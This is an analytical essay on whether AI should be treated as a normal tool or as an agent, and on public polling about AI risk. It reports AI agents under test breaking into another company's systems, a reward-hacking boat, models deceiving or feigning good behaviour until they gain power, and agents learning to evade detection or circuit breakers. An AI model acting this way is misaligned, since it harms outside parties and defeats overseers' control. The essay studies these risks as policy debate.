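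### Why defend against misuse downstream

Developers usually try to prevent misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can't be the main defence, because whether a request is harmful depends on facts that the model often lacks. In their example of phishing, an attacker collects details from an employee's social media profiles, has a model write a persuasive personal email that tricks the employee into giving away a password, and then uses the password. A marketing department might ask for a very similar email, and the attacker's purpose is evident only in the attacker's own software, which connects the steps.

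A model that refuses everything an attacker might ask for is useless for a lot of honest work, but one that doesn't will give the attacker the email. A developer could try letting the model see more about each user, such as their search history, so that it could judge their intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this because anyone who broke in could get a great deal of personal data. They think the idea appeals to people who picture the model as a humanlike assistant they can hand safety decisions to. This is the essay's clearest example of how someone's picture of AI can change the safety measures they recommend.

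Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is to defend "downstream", at the points where an attacker has to use the model's output. Against phishing, that means email filters, browser warnings, operating systems that block unauthorised access, and staff training, all of which already exist because of human attackers. Against biological weapons, it means controls on buying materials and the screening of orders. They also want defenders to have the best models. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software. A model trained to be useless for that job wouldn't help defenders, and determined attackers could train their own. Narayanan and Kapoor would still keep alignment training, which they credit with reducing harmful and biased outputs and slowing down casual attackers.

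Phishing suits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument unusually well, because a phishing email is harmless in itself. Someone who asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily reveals much more about their intent, and refusing to answer deprives the public of less. Downstream defences also let some threats through, as the DNA-screening software in Clark's newsletter did. The essay therefore makes a stronger case for adding such defences than for relying on them. People who see AI as a tool also don't necessarily support every way of preventing misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor are enthusiastic about defences in society, doubt the value of refusals and mostly oppose limits on who may have a powerful model.

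### Misalignment as a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor use "misalignment" to include cases where a system works exactly as designed or commanded, but the design or command left out something people cared about. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They put it in the same category as the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true figure was either zero or 100 percent, and further measurements settled which, whereas measurements cannot settle the risk of nuclear war in the same way.

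Narayanan and Kapoor think it may be zero because organisations extend trust gradually. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI that has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do it. They doubt that it would get the chance. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. A cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's insides and use other AI systems to catch it. They also mention the racing boat that worried Clark, but expect agents trained in that way to be more useless than dangerous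 in the open-ended real world.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, the more important risks are inequality, mass surveillance, lost jobs and concentrated power, which arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests.

AI Futures Project objects that the line between speculative and other risks is blurred. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, for example. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. The group also recalls that in early March 2020, some people didn't worry about a coronavirus pandemic because they thought it depended on too many unproven assumptions. The first objection is a good one, but the pandemic comparison is less fair to Narayanan and Kapoor. They don't ignore the danger, since they recommend early warning systems and more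 funding for research on AI risks.

AI Futures Project also doubts that anyone checks as carefully as the argument about gradual trust requires. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but the group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that occasional use isn't dependence. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. This reply is more convincing about the economy than about safety, because a single bad answer about a dose can hurt a patient however little time the doctor spent on it.

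On control, AI Futures Project compares ordinary computer security with espionage. A good password stops ordinary criminals, but it won't stop a determined national intelligence service. Spy agencies therefore also try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy, and the group sees alignment as the equivalent precaution for AI. It agrees that access limits and monitoring are valuable while AI remains near human level, and that they might work indefinitely if AI stayed there. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI will go far beyond that level. The group expected AI to begin improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by self-improvement.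 The two sides now roughly agree about what would prove the framework wrong but disagree about how likely it is, and deciding whether AI is a species doesn't help to settle that.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

The 2025 essay contrasts two strategies, nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation limits who can obtain powerful AI, through export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that each strategy could backfire if they are wrong about AI. Spreading open models gives defenders better tools and prevents a few companies from holding all the power, but it could make a superintelligence impossible to contain. Restricting models might help with containment, but it would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to a flaw in the same few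 systems. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore start with measures that would help whether or not they are right, such as protection for whistleblowers and mandatory accident reporting.

Thompson called the essay one of the best and wisest pieces he had read about AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He thought AI's dangers might emerge without warning, even to its developers, which could justify "extraordinary regulations" to keep companies from selling products that were too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2026 in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson hadn't defined "extraordinary", so they proposed three features that would make a regulation extraordinary.

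An extraordinary intervention tends to be precautionary, restricting people because of harms that officials expect but that haven't occurred. It also tends to limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, such as the companies that make a tool instead of the criminals who misuse it. And it tends to bypass the normal process of government through emergency declarations or executive orders. A measure can be extraordinary without having all three features, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. A licensing law passed by Congress would have only the first two, while an executive order banning open-weight models before they had hurt anyone would have all three.

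Narayanan and Kapoor then consider what AI nonproliferation would require. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, because the techniques are widely known and the models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best. To hold dangerous capabilities back for longer, a government would have to control open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and eventually perhaps what researchers may publish. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

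Narayanan and Kapoor's model for resilience is the internet's response to worms, programs that spread from computer to computer and caused billions of dollars of damage. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and got better at distributing fixes, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the transition was painful, with 15-year-olds able to knock major websites offline, and that AI could upset the balance again. They are most worried about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which they want tested with AI before attackers find the flaws.

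The short lead of the best models is a weaker argument against restrictions than it first appears, because a few months can matter a great deal if defenders use them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders that time. They also acknowledge that resilience requires passing laws, funding many agencies and getting them to cooperate, and that the American federal government is bad at this. If that doesn't change, a country that rejects restrictions may end up without resilience too. The reply is almost entirely about misuse. It doesn't revise the earlier essay's claim that the same downstream defences will be enough against an AI system that causes harm on its own initiative.

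### Does anthropomorphism misdirect safety work?

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly argue that humanlike pictures of AI are inaccurate. In *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong*, an opinion article for Project Syndicate, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) goes further and argues that these pictures have led people to work on the wrong problems. In his view, what matters about any technology is who controls it, what they want and which rules bind them. He says no amount of safety research would have prevented a man from using a car as a weapon at a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017. People who believe that AI systems have personalities may conclude that the only solution is to give them good values, but Acemoglu thinks the belief is false and that good values would not be enough.

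He supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks, arrives at some time T, perhaps 2040, and that no AI acts for itself before then. One year before T, AI is already extremely capable, and an organisation he calls Corporation X controls it. Corporation X could use it to destroy democracy, or could damage democracy unintentionally just by enriching its shareholders. Aligning the AI wouldn't help, because Corporation X would decide what to do with it.

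The thought experiment shows that AI can be very dangerous while people control it, but not that the danger is smaller after T. It also excludes autonomous AI before T by definition, since Acemoglu says that if systems became self-acting earlier, that day would be T. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 make it harder to assume that T is far off.

Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* more sharply criticizes an earlier opinion article by Acemoglu for listing the harms AI already causes and then telling readers to stop worrying about superintelligence. It compares this to arguing that nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100 because climate change already contributes to hurricanes. The 2024 article is harder to dismiss this way, because Corporation X ought to frighten even someone who is sure that AGI is coming.

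Other scholars make related criticisms. In the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Mueller calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, writes that the terms people use for AI "misdirect public concern", and blames both the panic about rogue minds and the utopian hype. In *AI is not an agent*, written for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) distinguishes between describing AI as a competitor, as a collaborator and as a tool. Margaryan places Harari's view of AI as an agent in the first group, and objects that it transfers agency from people to machines, or really to those who design and control them. Calling AI a collaborator sounds friendlier but, Margaryan argues, makes the same mistake, because real collaboration needs partners who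 can both take moral responsibility.

Margaryan and Harari may disagree more about the meaning of "agent" than about machines. Margaryan requires an agent to act with forethought and intention, regulate itself and reflect on itself, while Harari requires only that it make decisions. A system could meet his definition but not hers, and the difference might not matter to someone whose server it hacked.

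Acemoglu and Margaryan support the claim that humanlike language has redirected safety work with arguments rather than measurements. Acemoglu suggests that talk of superintelligence helps technology companies attract investors and talent. This is plausible, but it explains why companies would talk that way, not what effect the talk has had. He also cites Anthropic's written "constitution" for its models as a product of the approach he considers mistaken. But a company might train a model on written principles because this improves its answers, whether or not anyone there believes the model has a personality. Showing misdirection would require evidence that people who see AI as humanlike worry less about misuse, or fund less work on it, than they otherwise would.

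Calling AI "normal" is also a way of framing it. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, treats the word choice as a rhetorical move at the very least. Calling AI normal makes some remedies, such as safety standards and staff training, look natural and others look hysterical.

### Two positions behind the word "tool"

Both lawyers in the freight company example treated the agent as an object without a will, but one blamed the user and the other blamed the vendor.

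According to the first position, a tool does what its user makes it do, so the law should find and punish the people who misuse it and leave the makers alone. In *Simulators vs Agents*, Will Petillo (2025) describes this as the outlook of much of the technology industry, in which AI is safe by default and "dangerous only through misuse". According to the second, the maker chose the design, tested it or failed to, and profited from the sale, so the remedy is product liability, which makes companies pay for harm from defective goods. In many places the injured person has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. Acemoglu's Corporation X fits the second position, though he calls for stronger institutions and democratic action to restrain companies and doesn't mention liability.

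Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a drawback when a restriction meant to prevent misuse burdens toolmakers instead of malicious actors. For accidents, though, they think the main responsibility should fall on developers and the organisations that deploy AI, with safety regulation wherever the market gives them too little reason to be careful. They list liability among the methods that have ended races to cut corners in other industries. They also see limits to liability, since the fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products and it is often unclear what caused a harm. The cause is usually fairly clear when a self-driving car hits someone, but researchers still disagree about what social media feeds have done to society.

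Calling a technology a tool does little to settle who is responsible for its safety. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of motoring, people didn't think car safety was the manufacturer's job. The public later came to hold manufacturers responsible for the safety of drivers and pedestrians, although the car had been a tool all along.

Critics who blame companies also object to lifelike language. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to how AI companies described the Hugging Face break-in. They warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour, and neglect the environment OpenAI had designed and the decisions its managers made, may end up building the company's defence for it. Sacks accused Anthropic of using frightening language to win regulation, whereas these critics suspect that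 the same kind of language could help a company escape blame. Both suspicions could be right about different companies, or about one company at different times.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) offers a third reading, which treats the incident as a "normal accident" rather than blaming a villain or a victim. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this term famous for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly. This reading puts the incident close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk.

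### Conduct that still needs an explanation

Even if Nguyen and colleagues are right that OpenAI's managers are to blame, someone still has to find out why agents that had been given a test attacked another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, as Nguyen and colleagues would point out, but METR's investigators also studied the agents' motives and reasoning.

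Engineers can ask why a bridge cracked without supposing that it had a motive. But the agents here did damage through a series of steps, such as getting online, finding a weakness and breaking in, which nobody had ordered and which all served one result. To explain those steps, an investigator has to look at what the training rewarded and what information the agents' actions were directed at finding. This means studying model behaviour, even if the investigator thinks of the agents as nothing more than software.

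Kapoor and Narayanan, the leading advocates of the normal view, accept that the incident needs explaining. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), which they published in September, offers what they call a middle ground between specialists in cybersecurity and in AI safety. The incident fits poorly with one part of their 2025 essay, where they expected a misbehaving system to fail in some unimportant setting before anyone gave it access to an important one. These agents did fail in a test, but the test was connected to the world well enough for them to harm outsiders. The incident also supports another part of the essay, because an environment with no way out would have stopped the agents whatever they were trying to do, and building one is the kind of precaution the essay recommends.

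### Harm by following instructions

Petillo's summary associates AI as a tool with misuse, and AI as an agent with the danger that it has goals of its own. This pairing fails even for completely obedient systems, which can cause harm without being misused or rebelling. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) contrasts two machines from films. Skynet, in the *Terminator* series, turns on people to preserve itself. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills the crew because it follows the logic of its mission. The commentary argues that HAL is the better warning, because a system can do enormous damage by pursuing exactly the objective people gave it.

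The commentary's real examples are less dramatic. YouTube's recommendation system promoted controversy and misinformation because these kept people watching. The commentary also says that trading programs optimised for speed and profit triggered a sudden market crash. Narayanan and Kapoor write only that automated trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, and they treat it as a success for ordinary regulation because it led to new circuit breakers. The commentary replies that future agents might learn to avoid setting off the breakers. It also claims that testing before release is meaningless for systems that keep learning afterwards, but then recommends stress-testing before deployment. The recommendation is sounder than the claim, since a test can reveal a dangerous tendency even if passing it doesn't guarantee safety.

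Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of misalignment includes a system that carries out a badly written order, so someone who thinks AI is only a tool still has a reason to study how models interpret instructions. A thermostat wired backwards would overheat a house even though it has no desires and the person who set it to 20 degrees did not misuse it.

### Neither tool nor agent

Another difficulty with this view is that something can be both a tool and an agent. *Agents, Tools, and Simulators* (Petillo, Herrington and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as something whose behaviour is best summarised by the results it brings about. It defines a tool by what it allows somebody else to do, so the word describes a relationship. A donkey is a tool to the farmer and also an animal with its own drives. The user's degree of control also varies. A person using a spreadsheet decides on every formula,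 while a person who tells an AI assistant to maximise returns and manage risk hands over most of the decisions.

They add a third category for language models, the simulator, which is best summarised by the patterns it reproduces. A language model is first trained to continue text as the people who wrote its training data would have. Because people have goals, the model can produce characters with goals even if it has none itself, much as a novelist can write a murderer's thoughts without planning to kill anyone. If a harmless-looking request happens to produce a deceptive character, the user hasn't misused the model, and it is hard to say that the model had a bad goal all along.

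Chess shows how the two kinds of system differ. Engineers could train one program to copy grandmasters' moves and another to win by any legal means. Both would look as if they were trying to win. In a position where grandmasters usually blunder, the first program would blunder too and the second wouldn't. Most of the time an observer would have trouble telling them apart, which makes the simulator account hard to test on a chatbot.

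*Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, by the same group, applies this to safety through the example of a program that trades shares. If the program is mainly an agent, punishing it for insider trading may only teach it to avoid detection. If it is mainly a simulator playing an honest trader, it will usually refuse to trade on inside information, but it may give in under pressure, as people do. The paper rates the potential for misalignment as high for agents and mild to moderate for simulators, and says that tools shift the burden to their operators. The group based these ratings on reasoning about the categories and didn't test any trading programs.

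A reader objected that people have their own aims, which can differ from other people's, so a faithful simulation of a person wouldn't be aligned either. The writers agreed, and said they had meant a narrower danger, the single-minded pursuit of some alien goal. They also don't regard current models as pure simulators. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced the circling boat, makes a model behave more like an agent, and most commercial models have had some of it. The writers expect trading firms to make their systems more agent-like for as long as the firms can get away with it, or trust the systems to weigh profit against risk as the firms would.

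## What the public believes about AI minds, and which risks it fears

Clark, Narayanan and most of the other people quoted so far work on AI or write about it professionally. If their descriptions shape public fears, those descriptions should show up to some degree in what ordinary people believe about AI. Polls can show how many people see a mind in AI and what worries them, but they can't show on their own where a belief came from. The share of Americans who allow that AI may have an inner life ranges from about a tenth to two thirds, depending on whom researchers ask and how.

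### Belief in AI minds

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey produced the first nationally representative figures on public belief in AI sentience. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, began the survey in the United States in 2021, and its questionnaire defines sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) used the 2021 and 2023 surveys and reported that 18.8 percent of adults thought some existing AI was sentient. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) gives newer figures, from November and December 2024. Of 1,099 adults recruited to match the census, 17 percent said that sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45 percent said they didn't, and 38 percent were not sure.

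Only one in six Americans believed that AI was already sentient, and fewer than half rejected the idea. People were just as hesitant about whether AI could ever be sentient, with 35 percent saying yes, 25 percent saying no and 40 percent not sure.

Pauketat and colleagues also surveyed 1,510 Americans on Prolific, a website where people take part in research studies. Only 11 percent of them said that sentient AI existed, and 64 percent said it didn't. The Prolific respondents were more educated, more liberal and less religious than the census-matched group. They were also more familiar with AI, and 64 percent had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of the census-matched group.

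People who more often read or watched stories, news and other material about robots and AI tended to attribute more of a mind to AI. The Prolific group's greater exposure should therefore have raised its scores, so the data don't support the conclusion that familiarity weakens the belief. Pauketat and colleagues couldn't identify what had lowered the group's scores. The link with exposure could arise because stories lead people to see minds in machines, or because people who already see minds in machines seek out the stories.

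The highest figure comes from a small study by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024). They asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT on a scale from 1 (clearly has no experiences) to 100 (clearly has experiences). About two thirds chose a number above 1. This doesn't conflict with the AIMS result, because the scale records slight doubts that a yes-or-no question misses. Someone who thought consciousness in ChatGPT barely conceivable might have picked 5, but would probably have answered "no" or "not sure" in the AIMS survey. People who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it, in line with the AIMS finding on exposure.

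Answers depend on which property people are rating, as well as on the scale. The AIMS questionnaire has separate ratings for thinking, feeling, having goals of one's own and seeking power. In July 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,110 American adults to compare AI with people. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44 percent thought AI was better and 18 percent thought it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33 percent thought it was better and 28 percent worse, and on creativity, 25 percent thought it was better and 37 percent worse. Respondents could rate AI's reasoning highly while believing that it felt nothing.

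Many more people worry about AI acting on its own than believe it is sentient. In CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans said they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The comparison is loose because the sentience figures are almost two years older and measure a belief about the present, not a worry about the future. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people fear an autonomous machine without thinking it feels, which is the position Clark took when he said sentience wasn't "load-bearing".

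### From search engine to friend

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked people for a metaphor for AI rather than use the word "sentient", which many people have never had to define. They recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, except in four of the months. Each participant completed the sentence "AI is like ..." and gave a reason. After discarding answers that resembled ChatGPT's own, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group metaphors with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand until 20 remained.

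Tools, such as calculators and Swiss Army knives, accounted for 10 percent of the metaphors, and so did brains. Search engines made up 9 percent, and assistants and robots 8 percent each. Only 2 percent were life forms, such as a plant that grows using whatever its surroundings provide. Another 2 percent were animals, including a tame wolf that is "really cool but has potential to be dangerous". Gods made up 1 percent and thieves 0.5 percent.

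Cheng and colleagues scored how human-like each metaphor was by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counts as human-like. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent over the period. They also measured how close each metaphor was in meaning to words people associate with warmth and with competence. Warmth rose by 41 percent, while competence fell by 8 percent.

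Over these months, Americans compared AI more often to teachers, friends and assistants, and also to robots, children and gods. They compared it less often to computers, search engines and mirrors. The share of comparisons to life forms showed no significant trend. Americans' picture of AI moved mostly towards a helpful person, with little sign of a shift towards Clark's creature in the dark.

The score is a rough guide to what people believe. Someone who calls AI an assistant may mean only that it does an assistant's tasks, and one participant who compared it to a robot added that it "has no feelings". Companies were also releasing and advertising AI assistants throughout the period, which could have changed the words people use without changing their views. Different people answered each month, and Cheng and colleagues say they can't tell from their data what caused the shift.

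Human-like metaphors were associated more with trust than with fear. People whose metaphors portrayed AI as warm or competent trusted it more and were more willing to use it. Human-like metaphors also predicted trust and willingness to use AI, but more weakly. Age, sex, race and use of AI together explained 12 percent of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21 percent. But women and non-binary people trusted AI less than men did, even though they gave more human-like metaphors, and people who called AI a thief trusted it very little. "Friend" and "thief" are both human metaphors but go with opposite attitudes, which is hard to explain if life-like descriptions simply make people afraid.

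In early 2026, few Americans thought first of rebellious machines when they thought of AI. In February, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults which technology first came to mind, for its report *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Chatbots were mentioned by 29 percent, and only 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. These first associations may not be the ones that guide people's fears, however, and the survey took place five months before the Hugging Face break-in.

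### Misuse or loss of control

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults released on September 30, is one of the few polls in which people had to choose between harm by AI's users and harm by AI itself. Asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity. Another 12 percent gave no opinion, and 2 percent volunteered that there would be no harm.

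Misuse still came first by 19 points even though the pollsters conducted the survey after what they called recent warnings about rogue AI agents, when fear of such agents might have been unusually high. But the question measures only which worry is larger, so a person who is terrified of both and slightly more afraid of terrorists gives the same answer as one who thinks rogue agents are a fantasy. One poll in one country also can't show whether the ranking is stable.

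In the same poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. These people may not all fear losing control of AI, because the question didn't specify how the threat would arise. Someone who expects a government or a terrorist group to use AI to make a plague could answer "very concerned" without believing that any machine will disobey. Polls about extinction are therefore a poor substitute for polls that distinguish misuse from loss of control.

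In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report on another poll, which asked about priorities without making people choose between them. About 8 in 10 American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half gave that much importance to promoting technological innovation. Evidently, many people name several priorities when they are allowed to. "Human control" is vague here, because it could mean a reliable way to stop a rogue agent or simply a rule that a doctor, not a program, makes the final decision.

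These figures come from different samples, so they can't show whether people who see a mind in AI are the ones who fear rogue agents. To find out, pollsters would have to ask the same respondents both questions. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show which view influences the other, so experiments that vary how AI is described are more informative about causes.

### Perceived risk and support for regulation

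For the largest recent study of public attitudes to AI regulation, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated AI on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" for human society, and said how far they agreed that it requires regulation. People who saw more risk or knew more about AI were more likely to want regulation. Political ideology made no significant difference.

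Lundgren and Tallberg then ran an experiment on what kind of regulation people want. Each respondent compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether they aimed to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms drew them up, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. That gap was about four times the size of the gaps for the other two features, and it was wider among people who saw AI as risky or its consequences as unpredictable.

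The experiment varied the proposals at random, so it shows that the stated aim affects people's choices. It couldn't randomise how risky each person already thought AI was, so fear may increase the demand for rules, or a cautious temperament may produce both the fear and the demand. The risk question also doesn't separate fear of a rogue agent from fear of fraud or job loss, so it can't show which fear leads people to want which kind of law.

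Differences between countries suggest that fear may not fully explain support for regulation. Support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest in India and South Africa, where it was still substantial. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of earlier research, finds that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. If that was still true in late 2025, China combined optimism about AI with strong support for regulating it. However, Chinese respondents' preference for safety over innovation was too small to be statistically significant. People may mean different things when they agree that AI "requires regulation", and some may expect regulation to help the industry grow.

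An older German survey did cover loss of control. Interviewers telephoned 1,506 people in June 2023, and about 70 percent feared that AI would become uncontrollable. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, later used the answers to build a statistical model of how the beliefs were related. The fear of uncontrollable AI was closely related to opinions about the European Union's planned AI law. In the model, 48 percent of people with a strong fear thought the law was not strict enough, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly rejected the fear.

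Fear of losing control had almost no relation to whether people wanted any legal requirements for AI. One reason is that 90 percent wanted them, which left little variation to explain. When nearly everyone favours some regulation, this fear may have more effect on how strict people want it to be than on whether they want it.

### The claim that extinction fears are a distraction

Some critics of extinction warnings say that they draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. The journal *Nature* argued this in a June 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price quotes the editorial at length and disagrees. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously, and he sees no reason why they can't care about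 both kinds of risk. The editors and Price disagreed about what people should worry about, but two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether one worry actually displaces the other.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

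The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. A second read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

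Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks (such as bias, misinformation and job losses) and benefits. In Study 1, they rated whether AI would cause or be capable of causing each outcome ("capability"). In Study 2, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years ("likelihood") and how significant it would be if it happened ("impact"). Study 3 included all three measures.

The table shows the main effects of reading the existential-risk headlines, in points on the rating scale. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

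| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
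| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

As expected, the headlines strengthened beliefs about existential risk, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Nearly all the ratings of immediate risks rose too, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those risks. Only the increase in Study 1 was statistically reliable. Even after reading about the end of humanity, participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally.

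The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read the existential-risk headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as the distraction claim predicts. The result only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. Perhaps a lost job seems less serious to someone who has just read about extinction. The larger Study 3 found no such drop, which is a good reason to suspect chance. But Study 3 wasn't an exact repeat, because everyone rated all the statements, while each participant in Study 2 rated only one of each kind. People may judge a harm differently when others are listed beside it. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fairer summary than their title.

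The German survey shows a similar pattern. In the statistical model, 56 percent of people who strongly agreed that AI would spread misinformation also strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 19 percent of those who strongly disagreed. People who are anxious about AI seem to worry about several risks at once.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments compared existential with immediate risks, which is not the same division as misalignment and misuse, so it is unclear how far the results bear on safety work. A deliberately made plague is misuse that could be existential, while a biased hiring program is an immediate harm that may be unintended. The headlines they tested could therefore leave people just as worried about bias and job losses and still change how they compare the risks from terrorists and rogue agents.

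The experiments also measured only opinions. A participant can rate every risk 9 out of 10, but a researcher assigned to deception tests can't work on bioweapons risks at the same time, and legislatures have limited time too. Distraction could therefore affect budgets and laws even if public concern never fell. Participants read only five headlines, whereas the critics were worried about years of coverage. They were also recruited from Prolific, whose users saw less risk in AI than the public did in the AIMS comparison. Pauketat and colleagues warn that a message that persuades Prolific users may not persuade everyone else.

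Some campaigners complain of the opposite, that talk of extinction moves too few people. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper by the Centre for Future Generations with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, argues that such messages have failed to produce sustained public action. It suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in the story that relates to their own lives. When the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children showed the most potential to mobilise people. The paper recommends campaigning on these everyday worries to create demand for laws that would also reduce the larger risks.

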